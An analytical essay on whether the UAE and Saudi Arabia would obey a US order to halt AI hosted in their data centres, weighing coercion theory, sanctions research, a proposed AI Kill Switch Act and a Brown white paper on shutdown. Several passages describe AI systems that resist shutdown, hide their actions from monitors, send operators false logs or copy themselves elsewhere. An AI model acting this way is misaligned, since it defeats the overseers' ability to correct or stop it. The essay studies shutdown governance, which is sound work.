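# Would Gulf dependence on the United States secure compliance with an order to halt AI?

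## What a US halt order would ask of a Gulf state

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building some of the largest artificial intelligence data centres outside the United States. American companies supply the chips, and American AI developers are among the intended users. Both states also rely on the US military for protection and have tied much of their investment to the American economy. Whether either government could refuse a US order to stop an AI system in an emergency depends a good deal on what the order would require and of whom. One view holds that neither could, because they depend on the United States in these ways.

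A halt order is an instruction from the US government to stop training or running an AI system at a named site. Training is the computation that produces a model, and it often takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Running a model, also called inference, means using the finished model to answer requests.

If US officials decided that a training run in Abu Dhabi had to stop the same day, someone would have to end the job or cut the power. Who would do that depends on who owns the model, who runs the computers and who owns the building. In the Gulf, these are often different parties.

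### The sites and who controls them

People often confuse the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi with Stargate UAE, its first phase. The campus would cover roughly 26 square kilometres and have room for up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres. Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster that G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. At full load it would draw almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres use today, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The rest of the campus was still only planned in late October. Reports of the cost also conflict. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, reported the minister's figure as the cost of a 5 GW project, whereas Reuters, in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian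 attacks, sources say*, gave $30 billion for the 1 GW phase alone.

G42 leads the whole campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. An American official who asked G42 to switch something off would in effect be asking the Emirati government, whatever the contracts provide.

G42 does not plan to run everything itself, though. When the partners announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, they said that G42 would build the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The operator is the company that runs the computers, and it may be neither the owner of the building nor the customer whose model runs on them.

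A halt order this winter would probably affect no more than 200 megawatts on the new UAE-US AI campus in Abu Dhabi, plus whatever runs in older data centres elsewhere in the country. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that a first batch of advanced AI chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). By August Khazna Data Centers, the Emirati company building the halls, had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was installing equipment inside. Its chief commercial officer expected to hand capacity to customers before the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In September six people told Reuters that the UAE was redrawing the plan because of the Iran war, probably as a network of sites across the country,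 but G42 said that work was progressing as planned. In October The National reported that the first phase's progress was still unclear.

Saudi Arabia's counterpart is Humain, which the kingdom owns through its Public Investment Fund and which plans more than 6 GW of capacity. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported in September that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for data centres in the kingdom. Humain says its building programme is on schedule despite the war, but the company's account of its plans gives little idea of how many machines an order could stop there now.

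### Whose model is it?

If an American developer runs its own model on machines that it or another American company operates, the order goes to a firm with its headquarters, staff and bank accounts in the United States. Its engineers can end a training run remotely, and it hardly matters that an Emirati company owns the building. OpenAI would be in roughly this situation in a data hall that Oracle operates, as would an American developer using one of Amazon's own data centres in the Emirates.

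A halt is harder to carry out when the American developer rents computing power from G42 or Humain and the Gulf company runs the machines. The developer can still stop its own job and revoke its passwords and access keys. But it cannot shut down the data center, and it may be unable to show that no copy of the model remains on the machines. If the developer refuses the order, or the system has stopped responding to the developer, someone with access to the machines would have to stop them, and those people work for a Gulf company under Gulf law.

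When a Gulf company runs its own model, no American is in the chain of command. The UAE already has such models, and Cabral mentions two: Jais, from G42's cloud and computing arm Core42, and K2 Think, from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Neither is an obvious target for an emergency order today, but this is the situation that would matter most if G42 or Humain trained a far more capable model on chips already in the country.

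The effect of a halt order also depends on whether it covers training or inference. Stopping a training run mostly delays the developer. Stopping inference cuts off a service that people are using, possibly including the host government. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE, once finished, could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. If it did, Washington would be asking the UAE to shut down a service its own ministries use.

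### What the host could do

The host state, meaning the government of the country where the data centre stands, may not need to do anything. If an American developer stops its own run, the Emirati or Saudi authorities only have to not interfere. The halt may reduce rental income, but it is a small favour between allies.

Asking a Gulf government to stop its own company is a larger request. The government would have to use its authority against a national champion because of an American judgement it might be unable to check. It would have to do this whenever a Gulf company was running its own model, or when an American customer could not or would not stop a system it was renting.

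A host state could also obstruct the order. A ministry could insist that any shutdown needs local approval, ask to see the evidence first, or keep technicians out of the building. In the most extreme case, it could post guards and have the run continue under new management. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) identifies a risk that governments may have lawful powers to make companies on their soil disclose data or change their operations. The paper leaves the country-by-country study of those powers to later papers, so it doesn't establish whether Emirati or Saudi law grants them. Host states could also gain leverage in a crisis if much of the American AI industry came to depend on sites that are slow and expensive to move.

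Dependence on the United States would therefore have to secure very different degrees of cooperation. If an American operator is willing to halt, the host government only has to avoid interfering, but if a Gulf company is running its own model, the government has to act quickly against its own firm.

### What legal force the order would have

No US statute binds a foreign government, so a halt order to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would be a request, backed by whatever threats and offers came with it. A halt order can legally bind an American company, however, and in June 2026 the US government showed how fast such an order can work.

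On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it had disabled both models for every customer because it could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter covered exports "to any destination worldwide" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic complied, although it thought the order disproportionate. The Commerce Department lifted the controls about three weeks later, DW reported.

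A letter like that, as worded, would cover an American model served from Abu Dhabi as well as one served from Ohio. Its legal basis is less certain. The department often sends American firms private letters requiring a licence for particular sales, mostly of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the breadth of this one had no precedent, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two novel steps: treating an AI model as an item under export control, and treating access to it as an export. Because the June order concerned finished models with customers, applying the same theory to a training run that nobody outside the company can use would be a further step.

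The host government may not have to order anything. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own training or testing during 2026 because of safety concerns. If the developer of the Abu Dhabi run were equally willing, it could stop the run before the host government had taken a position.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give shutdown orders a clearer basis by empowering the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23. On November 26 it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed in the remaining weeks of this Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it does not pass by early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

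The bill applies to systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and that, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down. The Secretary could order any of those steps after a "covered incident", having consulted the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Such incidents include:

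- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage;
- interference with a lawful shutdown instruction;
- a system hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, where the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

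The Abu Dhabi scenario fits these conditions poorly. The list of required abilities includes inference but not training, and a model still in training has no customers and has earned nothing, so its developer may not count as a covered company with respect to that model. The incident must also have already happened. The text is therefore narrower than the power described in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026), which seems preventive because it covers systems judged capable of "catastrophic harm".

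The bill mentions foreign sites only to allow investigations outside the United States "consistent with applicable law". An order to OpenAI could presumably require it to shut down its model wherever it was running, because the duty falls on the company. It is less clear that an order could reach G42 or Humain running its own model. The definition of a covered company is not limited to American firms, but US courts presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. Fines could be enforced only against assets within reach of an American court. Washington can also put pressure on a host country through the supply of chips, on which it issued a new export rule in July 2026, but this does not give it the power to command that country.

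### Switching off a system at home

The same run would not be easy to stop in Virginia. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, an October 2026 white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues examine what would happen if an AI system escaped its deployer's control and the authorities wanted to cut its electricity. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this quickly. If private firms did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

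The paper lists the possible responses in order, with cutting power last because it is the least precise and most costly. It covers only American domestic authority. The last column below extends the list to a data hall in Abu Dhabi where G42 runs the machines for an American developer.

| Rung | Action | Who acts in the US | Why it might fail | Who would act in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely | Developer, with G42 watching the hardware |
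| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds credentials nobody knows about | Developer and G42 |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control | Developer |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | G42 |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Network companies, internet exchanges, building operator | One missed connection is enough, and legal powers are untested or ill-suited | Local network companies, on the state's order |
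| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power, or computing outside US jurisdiction | Emirati utilities and government |

From the fourth rung on, nobody in the last column answers to the US government. A US court order could eventually force an unwilling operator in the United States to comply, but it would have no effect on a building in Abu Dhabi without Emirati cooperation.

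Colgan and colleagues give an example that resembles the rental arrangement. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased data-centre capacity. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organisations while sending its operator false logs. The contract specifies what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the adapted system and no way to shut it down.

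Cutting off a data centre might be easier in some ways in the Emirates than in the United States. State-backed bodies there plan power generation, transmission and much of the demand together, as The National points out, so a government that had decided to cut a site off would probably face less litigation than an American governor. This supports the argument from dependence, since an Emirati government that agreed to help might well act faster than US authorities would at home. But backup power has kept data centres running in two recent cases after they lost the grid, according to the Brown paper, and the revised Emirati plan includes duplicated power and cooling, which would protect a site against disconnection as well as Iranian missiles. In practice, a shutdown would require G42's cooperation inside the building.

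The Brown paper limits its conclusion to a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. It accepts that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. It also cautions that cutting power is unlikely to work against a system that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order. Even full compliance by Abu Dhabi would achieve little against such a system.

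### Seizure and refusal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case against trusting Gulf hosts in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that developers might train and run superhuman AI on the clusters then being planned. If those clusters were in Gulf autocracies, he warned, the models could be stolen, and rulers could seize the data centres once the AI race intensified. Even an unspoken threat of seizure would give those rulers influence over the technology. He wanted the clusters built in the United States or in close democratic allies.

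The reply is that a ruler who seized a cluster would be throwing away what his state depends on. He would need American chips to keep the cluster competitive and American forces to defend the country, and American sanctions could reach much of the national wealth. Reuters reported that the UAE has already agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for chips. That bargain is better evidence of the UAE's alignment with the United States than Al Otaiba's statement in May that "We are not hedging," because an ambassador to Washington would say that in almost any circumstances.

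The reply answers a charge of seizure, but a halt order could fail through something much milder. The host might ask for proof, and in June even Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. It might also want someone more senior to confirm the instruction, or wait to see which side prevailed in a Washington divided over halting. Even if Aschenbrenner is wrong about seizure, the training run could still be going the morning after the order. For the reply to cover a halt order, dependence has to both deter seizure and make a government comply promptly when it may doubt there is an emergency.

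## When dependence produces compliance

Egypt depended heavily on the United States but still refused an American request during the war in Gaza. It has received more than $85 billion in American assistance, including over $50 billion in grants for military equipment, training and services. When President Biden sought its help with Palestinians fleeing the war, the Egyptian government refused to let them in, citing national security, and the United States turned to delivering aid instead (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

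A state can depend on another's support, and stand to lose something important without it, yet still refuse what the other asks. Washington could not take back the aid it had already given Egypt, so only future aid could influence Egypt's decision, and only if Egyptian leaders thought they would lose it by refusing and keep it by agreeing. A Gulf ruler ordered to halt AI would likewise have to judge whether refusing would end American support and whether complying would preserve it.

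### A decision rule

Five quantities determine whether a host government does better by complying with a halt order or by refusing it:

- B is what it gains by letting the system run on, including rent, services and the value of not being seen to give way.
- L is its loss if the United States carries out the threat, after counting whatever it can get elsewhere.
- q is the chance of that loss if it refuses.
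- a is the chance of the same loss even if it complies.
- D is the harm it expects to avoid by halting.

If the government refuses, it gains B, suffers D and runs a risk q of losing L, so refusing is worth B − D − qL. If it complies, it gives up B and avoids D but still runs the risk a, so complying is worth −aL. Complying is the better choice when

D + (q − a) × L > B

A threat is credible when q is high. An assurance, which is a promise to spare a target that complies, works by lowering a. Both numbers are the host's own estimates, so a threat is not credible if Abu Dhabi or Riyadh thinks officials in Washington are bluffing, however determined those officials privately are.

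The table works through three cases. The units are invented and the numbers are only an illustration, not estimates for either Gulf state.

| Case | L | q | a | B | D | D + (q − a) × L | Host's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable threat, little at stake | 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 20 | 0 | 50 | Complies |
| Doubtful threat, much at stake | 100 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 80 | 0 | 10 | Refuses |
| Same threat, but the host fears the system | 100 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 80 | 90 | 100 | Complies |

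The host is equally dependent in all three cases, because L is always 100. In the second case, it thinks Washington probably won't act if it defies the order, and it suspects it might be punished even if it complies. To secure compliance, Washington could raise L above 800, or it could leave L at 100 and change the probabilities. With q at 0.95 and a at 0.1, the left side rises to 85 and the host complies.

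In the third case the threat is as weak as before, and the host complies because it fears the system. D alone exceeds B, so the host would have halted without any threat. An outside observer might mistakenly credit American leverage.

A large L therefore does little to secure compliance if the host doubts the threat or thinks complying would not make it safer. When q and a are equal, L does not affect the host's decision. If complying made the loss more likely, a larger L would push the host towards refusal.

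The rule assumes that a government either complies or refuses, but one that stalls for a few hours may keep some of B while it learns more about D and q. A host could therefore prefer compliance to outright refusal and still comply too late. The rule also treats the state as a single decision-maker. That is a fair simplification in Abu Dhabi, where the national security adviser also controls G42, but even there the losses affect the decision only as far as the people deciding care about them.

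### Threats and assurances

In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force. A coercer gets the target to hand over what the coercer wants instead of taking it by force. The target therefore has to know what the coercer wants and believe that complying will avert the threatened harm. As Schelling put it, "Coercion requires finding a bargain". A halt order is coercion in this sense wherever Gulf staff would have to stop the machines.

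Schelling added that a state's willingness to inflict harm depends on how much the target can hurt it in return. If American forces use bases in the host country, or American companies need its computing capacity, carrying out the threat would also harm the United States. Even if the host would lose ten times as much as Washington, it might doubt that Washington would accept its own smaller loss over one training run. Mutual dependence therefore lowers q without changing L.

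Carrying out a threat may also destroy the leverage behind it. In a later chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is hidden. The mate laughs, because a dead man can't tell them. Similarly, a supplier that permanently cuts off a customer has nothing left to withhold.

The same chapter distinguishes deterrence, which keeps someone from acting, from what Schelling called compellence, which makes someone act. Compellence is usually harder, since the threatening side has to act first and often keep up the punishment until the target gives in. A halt order requires only deterrence if OpenAI is stopping its own run in Abu Dhabi, but compellence if G42 is running its own model.

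Schelling also gives a good example of dependence producing compliance. In June 1945, French troops under Charles de Gaulle were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which France meant to annex. President Truman notified de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended completely on those supplies, and they withdrew. L was enormous, and B was only a small piece of frontier. Truman only had to stop shipments, which made q high, and the demand was narrow enough for the French to expect supplies to resume once they left.

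But Schelling also observed that cutting off supplies does little on the first day and not much more on the second, and a halt order might have to work within hours. The prospect of a later loss can persuade a government to comply immediately, but only if it expects Washington to keep up the punishment after the emergency has passed.

More recent work has concentrated on the risk that remains after compliance (*a*). *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps a state takes to make its threat believable also make its promise of restraint less believable. Pauly gives several reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies. The coercer may keep up the pressure because it has other demands. Another party with its own power to punish may not be satisfied. And a concession may reveal something that invites a new threat.

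All of these could trouble a Gulf government. It has other disputes with Washington, Congress can punish it even if the president is satisfied, and proving that a system has stopped might mean letting American inspectors see whatever else is on the machines. Pauly suggests a remedy for each. The coercer can separate the demand from other disputes, show that it controls anyone who might spoil the deal, and tell the target what it already knows about the target's activities. The United States seems to emphasize threats over such assurances. In the US National Security Strategy documents that Pauly examined, published from 1987 onwards, threats outnumbered assurances by thirteen to one on average.

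Pauly's main evidence comes from archives and interviews on the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, none of which was a US ally in the disputes he studied. Friendly states probably start with a lower *a*, but they have a different problem. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes between "if you comply, I will not harm you" and an ally's promise, "I will defend you." A believable threat to withdraw protection damages the second promise. A host that complied would keep its protector but learn that its protection was conditional.

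*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul and co-authors, argues that a stronger state finds it easier to make believable threats but harder to make believable promises of restraint, so it also needs a reputation for restraint. The paper supports this with a survey experiment in which a national sample of Americans responded to a hypothetical dispute with China. The experiment is useful evidence about how ordinary people reason under threat, but it doesn't show how a Gulf ruler would weigh a threat from his main protector.

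### Pressure on friendly states

The best support for the argument from dependence comes from research on coercion between allies. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, combined game theory, statistical analysis and case studies of Russia's dealings with the newly independent former Soviet states and of US efforts to halt nuclear proliferation on the Korean peninsula. He found that states rarely sanction their allies but can win significant concessions when they do, whereas they often sanction their adversaries and gain little.

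Drezner attributes this to both sides thinking about future conflicts. A government that expects many more fights with the sender resists, because conceding now would strengthen an opponent in later disputes. An ally expects fewer fights and has less reason to worry about setting a precedent. In the decision rule, friendship makes B smaller. This would favour Washington in the Gulf as long as the host saw the halt as a one-off request, but the advantage would shrink if the host expected more orders.

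*Serious about Sanctions* lists three American successes of this kind: financial pressure on Britain and France during the 1956 Suez crisis, economic pressure on allies seeking nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and the use of loan guarantees in 1991 to get Israel to stop building new settlements. It also reports a competing explanation, that pressure on US allies tends to work because most of them are democracies. If that explanation is right, the record is much weaker evidence of how two Gulf monarchies would respond.

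The allied success rate also depends on which threats senders choose to make. In the model that Drezner tested statistically in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998), a sender that expects few conflicts threatens sanctions only if they would cost it little and hurt the target a great deal. Threats against allies are therefore disproportionately of this kind, and we can't infer from their success how a threat that would cost the sender a lot would fare against an ally.

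Military protection can also secure restraint, although perhaps only if the protector is prepared to withdraw it. Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) studied West Germany's pursuit of nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969. It concluded that a patron may also have to threaten to abandon an ally militarily to stop it from building the bomb, whereas a prominent theory held that a powerful patron could do so by guaranteeing the ally's security. Only a conditional guarantee opens a gap between a and q. An unconditional guarantee lowers a, but it also lowers q because the client expects protection whatever it does.

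West Germany is probably the closest parallel to a halt order in these studies, because it relied on American protection and gave up a technology it had reasons to want. But this is a single case, and the bargaining lasted fifteen years.

Political scientist Nicholas Miller's work covers many more countries. *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile, reports that nearly a dozen states started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since. Miller attributes the decline to a US policy, launched in 1976, that made military and economic support conditional on forgoing the bomb. He found that the more a state depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain. South Korea and Taiwan abstained even though both faced severe security threats and had already started programmes.

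That is direct evidence that dependence can restrain a government on a matter of national survival. However, Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that since the late 1970s sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear programmes but have failed to stop programmes already under way. That is a problem for a halt order, which would have to stop AI work already under way. South Korea and Taiwan don't necessarily contradict Miller, since a very dependent state may give in to the threat of sanctions. Sanctions are then imposed only on states that were willing to bear them.

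Compliance with a halt order is harder to secure because the AI system is already running. But the order may also require a smaller sacrifice, since pausing one system is much less to give up than a national weapons programme.

Miller thinks the threat became credible when Congress wrote the penalties into law and the United States began imposing them regularly. Potential proliferators could then see in advance what they would lose. The AI Kill Switch Act would not give a halt order in the Gulf the same credibility, because its fines fall only on companies.

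Dependence on imported technology can produce compliance, as dependence on military protection can. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that civil nuclear programmes don't make weapons programmes more likely, partly because they attract monitoring and make a state more vulnerable to sanctions. Imported AI chips could create a similar vulnerability, though a cut-off might hurt a data centre and a reactor programme at different speeds.

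Reviewers of Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, largely accepted the case for sanctions. In ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, a discussion among security scholars, Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on the role of sanctions from the mid-1970s "convincing". The roundtable also raised the problem of assuring other states that the United States will keep its promises, since President Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal showed how tempting it is for a president to abandon a commitment made by a predecessor from the other party. Miller (2019) recommended giving prompt and meaningful sanctions relief to states that strike a bargain, and putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes. A Gulf ruler could reasonably ask whether the next administration would honour a promise that this one made during an emergency.

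### When power and aid fail

Studies of military threats are less encouraging. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it didn't. The targets complied fully in 87, or 41.4 per cent. Challengers that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded in 36.2 per cent of 163 attempts, compared with 59.6 per cent of 47 attempts by challengers that spent less.

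Pauly reports that American threats succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on the count. Cebul cites Robert Art and Patrick Cronin's study of 15 prominent cases of US coercive diplomacy, which found no complete successes and more failures than partial successes.

These figures don't measure the chance that Abu Dhabi would obey. Most of the episodes involve rivals, whereas Washington would be threatening to withhold something from a partner, not to attack it. Sechser also compares one factor at a time, without adjusting for others. A critic on the political science blog Duck of Minerva pointed out that, taken at face value, the data make military weakness "a key asset in coercive diplomacy", which contradicts most of what scholars have believed about power.

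A less strange explanation is that weak states have more to fear if a threat fails, so they probably threaten only when they expect to win, while strong states can take more risks. Sechser makes this argument in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, using a formal model in which more powerful coercers make larger demands, which fail more often. Power still benefits the coercer overall.

The model also shows why a weak target might resist. The coercer doesn't know whether its target is weak or tough, and giving in reveals weakness. Suppose, again in invented units, that a weak target facing a single demand would concede anything worth up to 70, and that it would lose 20 more from war than a tough target would. If a second dispute is possible and counts half as much as the first, the weak target's limit falls by half of 20, to 60. It would then fight over a demand of 65 that it would otherwise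 have accepted, because fighting makes it look tough and keeps the next demand down.

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) applies similar reasoning to the Soviet Union's demands on Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted islands, a naval base and a new border to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, fought for more than three months and then ceded more territory than Stalin had first asked for. Sechser argues that a challenger can overcome such resistance by demanding less or by compensating the target for the damage to its reputation. Strong challengers tend to underestimate that damage, so they offer too little.

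For a halt order, B should include the host's reputation, because a government that shuts down its national AI company once shows that it is willing to, and Washington may ask again. A 48-hour pause with compensation for lost revenue would harm the host less than an indefinite shutdown, but American officials who assume that a dependent partner has no choice may not think to offer such a pause.

Military aid has a disappointing record as well. *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (2011), by Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li, found that, with limited exceptions, more US military aid led to less cooperation. Recipients that did cooperate tended to receive less aid afterwards. The study measured cooperation from recorded events between governments and controlled for how similar the two states' preferences already were. An earlier version, Tessman and Sullivan's *Bang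 for the Buck?*, covered 1990 to 2004 and used several statistical methods, including models designed to correct for selection.

The first result fits what the researchers call "reverse leverage": the United States gives the most aid to the states it needs most, and those states can resist its demands with little risk. The second result is a problem for assurance, because a government that loses aid after cooperating has little reason to think compliance protects it.

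Neither result applies directly to the Gulf. The UAE and Saudi Arabia mostly buy their American weapons instead of receiving them as aid, and an average over years of ordinary diplomacy may not predict behaviour in an emergency. The interpretation is also open to dispute. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) starts from the same negative relationship between conditional military aid and security cooperation, but it treats counterterrorism assistance as insurance and holds that such aid only appears to fail. The safest conclusion is that the amount of support a state receives is a poor guide to how much it will do in return.

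### Demands that leave no record

All of this evidence has a selection problem because the disputes that researchers can observe are not a representative sample of the demands that states make or consider making. Schelling noted that successful threats are the ones nobody has to carry out. If a government drops a plan because it expects American anger, there may be no threat to record. Sechser excluded implicit demands from his data because he wanted cases where both sides understood what the challenger was demanding.

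Suppose Washington makes 100 requests of its partners. They quietly grant 70. Washington publicly threatens them over the other 30, and they give in on 9. A historian who saw only the public threats would find a success rate of 30 per cent, although partners met 79 of the 100 requests.

The success rate can also overstate how often partners comply. Suppose officials had considered another 100 requests and dropped them because they expected a refusal. Partners would then have complied with 79 of the 200 things Washington wanted, or about 40 per cent. Officials also soften demands before making them, so a success may only mean that they asked for something the partner was already willing to give.

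Miller's findings show that hidden successes can be important. Anyone who looked only at countries under nuclear sanctions would conclude that sanctions don't work, because the countries that the threat deterred were never sanctioned. For the same reason, a shortage of public Gulf concessions wouldn't prove that American leverage is weak. But it would be equally wrong to assume that Gulf states have often complied in secret, since we would also see few public concessions if Washington had avoided asking.

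In ordinary diplomacy, American officials can choose which demands to make, wait for a better moment or settle for less. An emergency would remove much of that freedom. If officials believed that an AI system had to stop that day, they would have to issue the order even to a host they expected to refuse. Hosts could therefore refuse halt orders more often than the record of past American requests suggests, even if that record were complete.

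## American military protection as leverage

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are under attack, so they need American protection more than they did a year ago. In the first month of the war that began on February 28, 2026, Iran launched more than 400 ballistic missiles and about 1,900 drones at the UAE. In October, Yemen's Iran-backed Houthi movement killed at least 16 people at Riyadh's main airport. Withdrawing American air defence now would impose a very large loss (L in the decision rule) on a host. But the threat of that loss would help enforce a halt order only if the host would feel the loss soon enough and believed that Washington would impose it.

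### What each state receives

American forces have long used Al Dhafra air base near Abu Dhabi and Prince Sultan air base south-east of Riyadh. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia both own American Patriot and THAAD batteries, which shoot down incoming missiles, and buy the interceptors from American manufacturers. Their air forces fly many American aircraft and need American parts to keep them in service. The United States can also use its satellites and radars to warn them of missile launches.

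The United States helps Saudi Arabia attack as well as defend itself. It provides intelligence, targeting and aerial refuelling for the Saudi campaign against the Houthis, according to *Saudi airport carnage puts Trump in 'difficult position'*, a Bloomberg report published by The Business Times in October.

If the United States withdrew this support, the Gulf states would miss some of it at the next attack and some only years later. The timings below are rough judgements and assume that the attacks continue.

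| Support | When the host would feel the loss | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Launch warning and tracking | At the next attack | Little money, but Americans in the country would be less safe |
| Air defence run by US crews | At the next attack if the crews hold fire; removing the batteries takes weeks | Exposed bases and an opening for Iran |
| Refuelling and targeting for Saudi strikes | At the next mission | Little |
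| Interceptor deliveries | Days to months, depending on stocks and the rate of attack | Little, since US forces are short of munitions themselves |
| Spare parts and maintenance | Weeks to months | Lost sales and a weaker partner |
| Bases and troops | Immediately as a signal, later in practice | Lost positions close to Iran and the Strait of Hormuz |
| New aircraft and tanks | Years | Lost sales |

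How soon a host would feel the loss of interceptor deliveries depends on how heavily it is attacked. Suppose it has 300 interceptors and fires two at each ballistic missile. The stock would last four days at the rate Iran attacked the UAE in the first five days of the war, about 38 missiles a day, and more than two weeks at the average rate for the rest of March, about nine a day. If Iran stopped firing, a missed delivery might not affect the host for months.

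A halt order may have to work within hours, and most of the measures in the table would not affect the host that quickly. Most of those that would hurt it at the next attack would also endanger Americans. Ending help with refuelling and targeting is an exception, because Washington could do it quickly and with little loss to itself. However, this would limit Saudi strikes in Yemen without weakening the defences around Riyadh, and the UAE would lose nothing.

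### What Washington has promised in writing

The United States has no published commitment to fight for either state. President Biden named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a title that only India had held before. The title provides for closer training, exercises and military cooperation, but does not oblige the United States to defend the UAE.

President Trump announced in November 2025 that he was making Saudi Arabia a Major Non-NATO Ally, a category in US law that brings privileges in defence trade and cooperation. Despite its name, the status does not bind the two countries to defend each other, and a president can revoke it at any time, according to Al Majalla's *No US-Saudi defence treaty yet, but a good first step*. Its benefits include simpler licensing for some sales of military goods, especially for space-related work, according to DLA Piper's *Saudi Arabia’s designation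 as a major non-NATO ally* (2025).

During the same visit, Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman signed a Strategic Defense Agreement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says the agreement makes it easier for American defence firms to operate in Saudi Arabia, provides Saudi money towards US costs, and affirms that the kingdom sees the United States as its "primary strategic partner". Trump also approved future deliveries of F-35 fighters and secured a Saudi purchase of nearly 300 tanks. The fact sheet mentions no commitment of American forces to defend the kingdom.

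Hartung (2025) noted in The Nation that the two governments announced the agreement without disclosing its full details, but he still considered it a giant step towards a formal commitment to defend the Saudi government, by force if necessary. The crown prince had wanted something stronger. The Soufan Center (2025) reports that he insisted on a pact resembling the US pledge to Qatar, under which Washington would treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to American security and respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures". Those measures include military ones "if necessary", so even the pledge to Qatar lets Washington decide whether to fight.

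The United States and Saudi Arabia have discussed a full defence treaty for years. In 2024 their officials were drafting one modelled on the 1960 US-Japan treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Saudi Agreements and Normalization with Israel*. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that such a treaty would need Senate ratification and, by all accounts, still depends on Saudi Arabia establishing relations with Israel. The most valuable promise Washington could make to Riyadh is therefore already tied to another demand, and Washington could hardly offer it in return for a halt to AI without giving up that demand.

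The lack of a binding promise of protection raises two probabilities in the decision rule. Washington could legally reduce its support immediately after a refusal, which makes a threat easier to carry out and so raises q, the chance of punishment for refusing. But a government also has less reason to think that complying would secure American protection, which raises a, the chance of the same loss after complying.

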